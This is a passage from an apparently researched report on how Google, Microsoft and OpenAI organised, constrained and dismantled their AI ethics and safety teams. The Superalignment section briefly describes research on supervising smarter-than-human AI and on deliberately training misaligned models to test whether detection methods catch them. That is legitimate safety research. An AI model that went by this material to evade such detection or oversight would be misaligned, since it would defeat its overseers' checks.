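In an email to staff, which Platformer published, Dean made two kinds of objection to the paper. His procedural objection was that Google required two weeks to review a paper, and the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline. He acknowledged that someone had approved it for submission. Employees who supported Gebru replied that late reviews were normal. In their data on earlier reviews, most approvals came just before the deadline, and 41% came after it.

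Dean's scientific objection was that the authors had ignored too much relevant research. He said they discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later work on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent ways to reduce it. Bender said she was open to adding other references. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the draft already had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their biases, though the authors argued that these efforts were not enough. This answers Dean on efficiency better than on bias, because measuring a bias is different from reducing it.

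Dean's point about energy had some merit. In 2021 Google researchers, including Dean, published a far lower estimate, about 3 tonnes, for the procedure behind the 284-tonne figure. The draft could not have included that number, but the episode suggests that experts could reasonably have asked for more caution about the older figure.

It is harder to explain why the Google authors had to withdraw over missing references. Reviewers usually ask for a revision to fill such gaps, and Gebru had offered to discuss one. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Removing the Google names would have separated the company from the paper's argument without correcting the citations. A company may decline to put its name on work it considers poor, but the complaint that the paper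 was too bleak suggests that Google's managers were also concerned about how the company's technology looked.

Some employees suspected commercial motives. One with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others blamed rivalry with responsible-AI teams that worked more closely with product managers. None of these explanations has been proved, and they could all be partly true.

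Google failed to stop the publication but kept its own name off the paper. The conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 under four names, and no author listed Google as an employer. One author signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited Mitchell and three other Google researchers whose names the paper omits.

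### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's dismissal. According to sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on allegedly discriminatory incidents. The company suspended her in January 2021, after the search set off a security system, and fired her on 19 February.

Google said an investigation had found that Mitchell breached its code of conduct and security policies. Fortune (2021) reported that the company accused her of removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

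Both accounts could be true. Notes about incidents at work could well contain colleagues' private data, and a company can have a valid security rule and still enforce it more readily against a critic. Without the files, outsiders can't tell whether Mitchell took business documents that had nothing to do with her complaint, or whether Google would have dismissed another employee for the same thing. Mitchell's case is weaker evidence about control over research than Gebru's, because Google's stated grounds did not concern anything Mitchell had published.

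### What the team could decide

The dispute made the limits of the Ethical AI team's authority fairly clear. The team could publish only with permission, which managers could withdraw after granting it, including on the advice of reviewers whom the authors were not allowed to identify. Before the dispute, outsiders had some reason to treat the team's critical papers as evidence that Google tolerated criticism, because publishing them could harm the company. The order to withdraw this paper showed that Google could refuse to accept that harm when a finding was unwelcome enough.

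The team could influence products only by persuasion. Product groups did not have to consult it and did not regularly set aside engineers for its recommendations, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody invited Gebru's, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics.

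Other people at Google could stop a release. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes review committees in several divisions and, above them, an Advanced Technology Review Council of senior executives. In 2018 the council backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. The Ethical AI team helped persuade the company to offer only a restricted service that identified public figures for vetted media customers. In 2019 a committee in the cloud division turned down a product for judging creditworthiness because it might discriminate by race or gender, and the division later stopped developing custom versions too. These cases come from Google's own account, but in each one the company made a specific decision that gave up possible revenue. Ethics staff could influence such decisions by advising the people who made them.

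Gebru had little chance of a successful appeal. The managers above Bengio were Kacholia, who had given the order, and Dean, who said that he and Kacholia had made the decision together. Neither the published emails nor Simonite mentions any right to take a dispute to the board. Two weeks after Gebru left, the remaining team members wrote to Pichai to ask for her reinstatement and for Kacholia's removal from their reporting line. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote of Kacholia, according to Fortune (2020). The public standing of the team's two leaders did not protect them from dismissal.

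### New leadership and new rules for research

On 18 February 2021 Google appointed Marian Croak, an engineering executive, to lead a new central organisation for responsible AI. Croak had served on the review council and had asked to read Gebru's paper before the dispute began. Google fired Mitchell the next day. The same day, NDTV reported, Dean announced the results of an internal investigation and a plan to clarify how researchers get papers approved. He apologised for not handling Gebru's departure with more sensitivity but did not withdraw his account of it.

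Google also promised to enlarge its responsible-AI staff. By the end of 2021 it described Croak's group as "growing to 200 experts". The figure was a target, and the group merged dozens of existing teams, so it does not measure how many people Google had added. The company reported that more than 19,000 employees had taken its courses on the AI Principles. Both figures measure activity, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted, although the same report gave the more informative examples about credit and facial recognition.

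Google wrote that it had made research review more consistent and transparent, and that personnel specialists would now review some sensitive departures. Both changes answered complaints Gebru had made. But a Google source told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Researchers might therefore understand the rules better but have less freedom. Google researcher Nicholas Carlini had already complained that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology.

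In 2021, the review council considered large language models, the subject of Gebru's paper. It decided that research could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the AI Principles. The council could impose conditions on a release, but by then neither Gebru nor Mitchell was at Google to advise it. In May, Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

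### Later reorganisations and the 2025 principles

Google moved its responsible-AI staff again in 2024. In January, Wired reported that the company was splitting up Responsible Innovation, the central team that had helped to apply the AI Principles since 2018, and moving its staff to trust and safety. In April, Pichai announced that the research division's responsible-AI teams would join Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to be closer to the people building its models. As with Meta's reorganisation, it was unclear from either account whether the staff had gained or lost a say over launches.

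In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles. It dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance, and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. This is a serious argument for some military work, but the change reversed a promise Google had made partly to calm its employees.

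Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected in the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that the company had acted without input from employees or the public. Google had written the 2018 principles and could change them on its own, so its review committees could use the ban on weapons to reject a project only as long as the company's leaders kept the ban.

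## Microsoft: one ethics team closed, a central office kept

In March 2023, soon after relaunching its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, Microsoft closed an ethics team called Ethics and Society. It kept a central office for responsible AI and said its overall investment in the field was growing. Current and former employees said the company had lost the group that connected its principles to product design. Both accounts can be true, because the office and the team did different jobs.

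### The division of labour

The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules. The main set is the Responsible AI Standard, an internal document from 2019 that Microsoft revised and published in 2022. It requires product teams to assess an AI system's possible harms early in development. The office also runs the Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews projects that could injure people, restrict their human rights, or affect their legal status or life opportunities. Employees must report such projects. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the reviewers then set requirements for reducing the risks.

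Aether is an advisory committee. It has produced guidance for security engineers on threats specific to AI, and researchers affiliated with it study how to find, measure and reduce risks.

Ethics and Society, whose members included engineers, designers and philosophers, worked with the people designing the products. A former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and wrote rules for areas that had none. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a planned product could do harm.

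Principles need this kind of translation because they are general. Fairness is one of Microsoft's six AI principles, but a designer cannot work out from it whether an image generator should accept the name of a living painter.

### From 30 people to none

Ethics and Society peaked at roughly 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the change to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording.

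Montgomery said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Because of this, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's effect on society and that the negative effects had been significant. Montgomery refused because "the pressures remain the same". But he also said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Product teams would do more of the work and take over the central group's responsibilities.

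The recording is better evidence than a former employee's memory would be, because it preserves the reason an executive gave at the time. But it is only one executive's account of what his superiors wanted. It also explains the October cut better than the closure five months later, which was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people across Microsoft.

Most of those who left the team in October moved to other jobs at the company. The remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 they joined a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

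Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to push for speed. It had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. As at Facebook, staff who wanted more time had no comparable figure for the harm they might prevent.

### The warning about Bing Image Creator

One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. Before the launch, the team described the tool's risks in a 2022 memo that Platformer quoted.

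When testers typed in an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, the resulting pictures were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could therefore copy an artist's style in seconds, which threatened the artist's income. The team added that few artists had probably agreed to let developers train a model on their work. It also objected to OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they created. The team wrote that it was "ethically suspect" to suggest that a user owned an image if the system had in effect reproduced someone else's picture.

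The memo proposed several remedies, including blocking users from entering the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' own work, which the tool would show to anyone who searched for an artist by name. The block on names would probably have been easier to build, though users could have evaded it by describing a style without naming the artist. The marketplace could have earned artists some money, but Microsoft would have had to set up a new business and persuade artists to join.

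Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganisation. Employees said the company had adopted neither remedy. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but the reply that Platformer reported did not specify any, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes helped artists.

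Executives could reasonably have objected to the filter, because artists have always borrowed from each other and copyright law generally protects particular works, not a style. But the memo said that some of the tool's pictures were hard to tell from an artist's originals, which is more serious than a general resemblance. Training on artists' work also carried legal risk. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of another image generator, and accused it of using more than 12 million images without proper permission.

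The memo also warned that complaints from artists would bring bad publicity, a risk serious enough to need a remedy "before it damages Microsoft's brand". Appealing to the company's self-interest was sensible for a team that relied on persuasion, but it meant that the case for protecting artists depended partly on how much bad publicity executives expected and how much they minded it.

The Ethics and Society team had examined the product before launch and proposed specific changes, which is more access than many ethics teams get. It apparently could not require Microsoft to make those changes. When Microsoft closed the team, it lost informed advice on product design, but there is no sign that the team had the power to stop a release.

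### Microsoft's reply and the staff counts

Microsoft told Platformer that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective". The office's work included reviewing sensitive uses of AI and "advocating for policies that protect customers". A larger office could therefore mean more product reviewers, more people who talk to governments, or both.

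Microsoft later reported that its "responsible AI community" grew 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 members to over 400. More than half worked on responsible AI full-time, and the added members included existing employees as well as new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, assumed that the responsible AI community did the work of about 300 full-time staff. An outside firm had counted 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023, so responsible AI accounted for at most about 4% of them. The estimate is rough because the group guessed how much time the part-time members gave. Whether 4% is too little depends on what the staff do.

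Even so, a full-time staff of more than 200 is several times the size of Ethics and Society at its peak. Microsoft's claim to have a large and growing programme is credible despite the closure of one small team.

Microsoft's more recent figures mostly measure activity. The governance chapters of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describe roles and committees but do not update the total of 400. They do show more testing and review:

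- The Sensitive Uses team received 300 cases in 2023 and more than 450 in the year to June 2026.
- The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.
- Staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026.

These numbers are large, and the red team works independently of the product teams it tests, but the totals do not show how many reviews led to a delay, a cancelled launch or a substantial change. In part of the process, employees answer a short set of factual questions and the system automatically sends them the requirements for their product's risk level. Meta's questionnaire worked similarly, although Microsoft reports that it added quality checks and that experts give guidance on the cases.

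### Why a headcount does not settle the dispute

Microsoft counted everyone with some responsibility for its AI principles, while its former employees were describing the specific job of working directly with designers to figure out what a principle meant for their product. Microsoft's total can rise even if fewer people do that job.

The hours spent on responsible AI can fall even as the headcount rises. Suppose a company closes a central team of seven full-time staff and asks 50 engineers to spend a tenth of their time on responsible AI. The headcount rises by 43, but the time spent falls from the equivalent of seven full-time staff to five. These numbers are invented, and Microsoft's total includes many full-time staff, but the example shows why a headcount should be reported with the hours worked.

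Whether any of these people can change a design matters more. Montgomery's plan to move the work into product teams had advantages. Thirty people cannot follow every product at a company as large as Microsoft, and an engineer on the product team hears about a feature long before a central reviewer does. Microsoft calls its embedded specialists Responsible AI Champions. One of them helped the team building Copilot for Security, a tool for analysts who respond to cyberattacks, recognise that the project might need a Sensitive Uses review. The team submitted the project for review early in development.

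The weakness of this arrangement is that a champion works inside the group that wants to launch the product, so one who loses an argument with a product manager needs support from outside that group. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across its organisation when she visited some years earlier. But she thought the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre.

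The Office of Responsible AI can provide that support when a written rule covers the case. For example, after the European Union prohibited certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, Microsoft barred its teams from designing or deploying systems for them. Senior experts can also set requirements before a generative AI product launches. Microsoft writes that when these experts find a gap, they "agree on further mitigations" with product teams and leaders, but it doesn't say there who decides if they can't agree. A formal review also has no effect if the company bypasses it, as happened when a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without approval from the review board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI.

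Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president, lead the Responsible AI Council, which is at the top of the system. According to Montgomery, Scott was also one of the two executives pressing for faster releases. His leadership could help the programme, because a chief technology officer can order changes that an ethics specialist can only request. But disputes between speed and caution may also go to someone with conflicting duties, as at Facebook. Responsible AI leaders report regularly to a committee of Microsoft's board, but such reporting does not itself give staff a right to appeal to the committee.

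The later history of Bing Image Creator shows that safety reviews can change a product. The tool now includes Microsoft's own image model, MAI-Image-2. In tests of that model's predecessor, reviewers found that harmless requests, such as one for people on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children the user had not mentioned. They worried that such pictures might put children in inappropriate situations, so they made the filters stricter, accepting that this would block some harmless images. Microsoft chose the example, but a specific change that restricted users is better evidence of influence than a count of reviews.

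The main risks Microsoft lists for these image models are explicit violence, nudity and harm to children. They do not include the imitation of living artists, the subject of the 2022 memo. However, Microsoft does test whether its systems reproduce protected text, such as song lyrics and news articles.

Microsoft has also rebuilt part of what Ethics and Society did. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to give product teams early advice on risks that its formal policies do not yet cover. Its published examples are AI systems that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. The former employee had described Ethics and Society as doing much the same job, writing rules where there were none.

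## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, four months after Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, OpenAI announced a catastrophic-risk team called Superalignment. Google and Microsoft had mostly described their responsible-AI programmes by the number of staff, but OpenAI promised its team a share of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people who knew its work said the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI said the research would continue elsewhere in the company.

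### The announcement

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike warned that AI systems much smarter than people might arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling such systems.

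The main problem was that OpenAI's training methods depended on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer can check a few lines of code, but probably not a million lines written by a system that programs better than any human. Sutskever and Leike therefore expected the methods of 2023 to fail on a superintelligent system.

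The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it help align more capable systems. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaved on tasks people can't. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. They would also test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment. They admitted that they might not succeed.

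The announcement gave the team no say over products. Other staff worked on the safety of existing models such as ChatGPT. The announcement addressed only one of the six questions about authority, the one about money and computing power.

OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them that "this is your time to make the switch!" The promise of computing power was likely to appeal to them, because few researchers outside the largest companies could afford experiments on the largest models. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one.

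OpenAI had promised the project less computing power than press coverage could lead readers to believe. The South China Morning Post presented the project as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. A reader could easily have concluded that a fifth of everything OpenAI ran would go to this research for the next four years.

### What the pledge could mean

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" exclude any computing power OpenAI secured after July 2023. Even the amount secured by then is uncertain, since a company can secure chips by contract years before it receives them.

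The timing was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never set out how to calculate the amount. The team did not know whether the pledge meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the computing power in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose that OpenAI could use 100 units of computing power in the first year and that its total tripled every year. On the more generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year. On the other, it would get 5 units a year, which add up to 20 only after four years. The last column shows what a casual reader of the headlines might have expected, a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power each year.

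| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units a year, as a share of the total | 5 units a year, as a share of the total | A fifth of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 units |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 60 units |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 180 units |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 540 units |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% (80 units) | 0.5% (20 units) | 800 units |

In this example, the casual reader would expect the team to get ten times as much computing power as it would under the generous reading, and 40 times as much as under the other. By the fourth year, the team would get less than 1% of OpenAI's computing power even under the generous reading.

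The team could still repeat its early experiments as its share shrank, because 20 units would support the same amount of work. But the team studied the most capable models, and experiments on larger models generally need more computing power. If the company's models grew with its total computing power, the team could run fewer and fewer experiments on the newest ones.

It is also unclear who was supposed to receive the computing power, because OpenAI pledged it to the problem, not specifically to the team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, including by scaling methods up and deploying them. If the pledge is read broadly, OpenAI could count computing power that product staff used to make a new model follow instructions.

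These ambiguities made the pledge a weak signal that OpenAI valued the research. Handing over a fifth of its chips would have been expensive, and a company that saw no value in the research would have found the expense harder to justify. But a company can easily make a promise that lets it deliver 1% a year until the fourth year, and outsiders can't show before then that it has broken the promise. A yearly minimum, with a published account of who used the chips, would have been much harder to reinterpret.

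### Refused requests for chips

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Like other research teams, it got an allocation from a budget that managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" computing power. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though its total was far below the promised 20%.

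The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. They said others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or losing their shares in the company under exit agreements that restrained criticism. Some may also have had a grievance. But six people gave consistent accounts of the shortfall, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

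According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary that appears to draw on the same investigation, adds that the chips were often the company's oldest. Both accounts are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than Kahn's interviews.

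If the figure is right, the team got much less than either 20% or 5% of the total in its first year. But the pledge could be read to mean that most of the computing power would come in the fourth year, so the percentage alone cannot prove that OpenAI broke its literal terms. The refusals are stronger evidence, because leaders who intended to deliver the promised amount soon would have had an obvious reason to approve the requests.

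OpenAI may have been short of chips. It had a popular product to run and new models to train, and Kahn does not report how often managers refused flex requests from other research teams. A general shortage would make the refusals less hostile, but it wouldn't excuse them, because a guaranteed share is most useful when chips are scarce and a team would otherwise have to compete for spare capacity.

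### What the team published

Despite the shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future AI system smarter than they are. The team wanted to find out whether the stronger model would do more than copy the weaker model's mistakes.

Kahn describes the experiments as successful, but researchers could still check the stronger model's answers, which they could not do with a superintelligence. The result was evidence that the approach deserved more work, though it did not show that the approach would still succeed when people supervised a model far more capable than themselves.

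One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. It is impossible to know whether those ideas would have worked, and the shortage does not prove that the research was promising. The team existed for less than a year of a planned four, so its publications are little help in judging whether the programme could have reached its goal.

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, wrote that some of the best ways to stop existing models from producing racist language or malicious software came from researchers mainly concerned with future systems. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to fund some alignment research, though not necessarily the longest-term work.

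### Sutskever's place on the board

Unlike the teams at Google and Microsoft, Superalignment began with access to the board through its co-leader. Sutskever was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. In November 2023 he voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told him of the decision. OpenAI's staff rebelled. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the decision, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board.

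Sutskever remained an OpenAI employee for another six months but did not return to work. Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it, contrary to some reports that he was leading it remotely. They also said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. That influence came from his personal standing in the company, so Leike could not acquire it just by taking over the job.

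Five sources said the team found it harder to get chips after the board crisis. One disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since an early shortage could have become worse, but they suggest different explanations. If managers had refused requests from the beginning, they can't have been punishing the team for Sutskever's vote. If most of the refusals came later, managers may have been retaliating, or, more simply, there may have been nobody senior left to argue for the team.

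### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

News that Sutskever was leaving OpenAI broke on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people.

On 17 May, Leike gave a very different account of his own resignation in posts on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months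 and that its research was getting harder.

Leike's posts are the strongest public evidence of the dispute, because he led the team and criticized OpenAI under his own name. But they are less specific than the accounts from Kahn's sources. Leike wrote that the team was "sometimes" short of computing power, and his complaint about priorities covered much more than that.

Sutskever's stated reason for leaving differed from the complaint behind the other resignation. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that he had ultimately left because he had a "big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He went on to found his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence. The deposition also covered his loss of trust in Altman, so he may have had several reasons for leaving.

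On the day of Leike's posts, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than 11 months after announcing it. About 25 people were still on the team, and OpenAI told them it would give them other positions in the company.

### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as new models raised the stakes. They called for rigorous testing, strong security and "a very tight feedback loop", and argued that practical experience with models would help OpenAI decide how to proceed. In the passages that Kahn quotes, they do not address the refused requests or the 20% pledge.

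OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research division. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* partly defends the change, although Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

As at Microsoft, there was a reasonable argument for moving specialists closer to the people whose work they hoped to influence. Alignment researchers who work beside the people training models can try their ideas on the newest system. Some of those who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Goldman.

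But the researchers no longer had a leader to request chips for them, much as Facebook's Civic Integrity staff had lost theirs. Outsiders also found it harder to check the pledge, because there was no longer a team budget to compare with the promised 20%. If OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, as its wording suggests, the promise still applied and OpenAI had until July 2027 to keep it.

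Altman and Brockman also emphasised a different kind of work, testing the models that OpenAI was developing. Sutskever and Leike had started from the claim that testing and human feedback would stop working once models were much smarter than the people judging them. Testing each model carefully doesn't address that concern, though it may give earlier warning that these methods are failing.

Whether the change of emphasis was sensible depends partly on how soon such models will exist. Critics of the field, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away and that warnings about human extinction were exaggerated. On that view, OpenAI lost little by focusing on existing models. But OpenAI could not easily make this argument, because it had written in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

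### How many people left

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Those who had left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

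Kokotajlo's estimate covers people who worked on AGI safety across OpenAI, so it does not measure losses from Superalignment alone. It excludes the larger number of staff who worked on the safety of existing products. The total also depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety. He knew the field and many of the people in it, but he had already left OpenAI when he gave the figure, and the company has the personnel records needed to check it.

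He did not claim that everyone had left for his reasons. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said, describing people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. Well-known AI researchers also had attractive offers elsewhere, and some turnover is normal. Showing that safety staff were unusually unhappy would require comparing their departures with those of other OpenAI researchers over the same months.

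Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, OpenAI's researchers faced a problem similar to Gebru's at Google, though he did not describe any paper that OpenAI had blocked.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson also called rigorous debate crucial, but did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer different ones.

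### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

The team came up again in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Witnesses still discussed OpenAI's safety teams as part of the argument over whether the company had kept to its mission.

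Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had done OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had chosen the team's subject and led the team, so his high opinion is unsurprising, but as chief scientist he could also compare its work with OpenAI's other research.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, testified on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had watched the company shift its focus from research toward commercial products. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She said it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without the work its safety teams had done.

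According to the same report, Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment along with her own team. But journalists had reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment. The May date is more reliable because it was reported at the time and the company told the remaining members then. Campbell was recalling events from more than a year earlier, and the newspaper may also have condensed what she said.

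OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI development needed massive computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony does not mention the 20% pledge, so it is not evidence for or against what Kahn's sources said about the refused requests.

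The judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict against Musk and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. The case concerned OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promise to dedicate computing power to alignment.

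## OpenAI's later safety teams, 2024 to 2026

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed or reorganised. Over the next two years the company closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and put its other safety teams under a vice-president who was also responsible for research. Newspapers reported that it had also disbanded the Preparedness team, but OpenAI denies this. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, and the man who led the writing of its system cards resigned.

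### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed AGI Readiness in October 2024, five months after it dissolved Superalignment. AGI Readiness had advised the company on how well prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure and his own departure together. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He said the team's economists would work under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other members would join various teams. He also wrote that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, though he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. Rosie Campbell, who testified in Musk's lawsuit, had worked on this team.

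Some of Brundage's projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment. Altman had announced its leader, Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. He left the company that summer.

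When OpenAI closed these teams, it lost two groups that studied the company as a whole, which product teams have little reason to do. Neither team's stated duties included holding back a model, so the closures did not remove a veto.

### One vice-president for research and safety

OpenAI's safety systems organisation dealt more directly with the company's models. Johannes Heidecke had run it since 2024. His work covered alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the use of written rules to score a model's answers during training.

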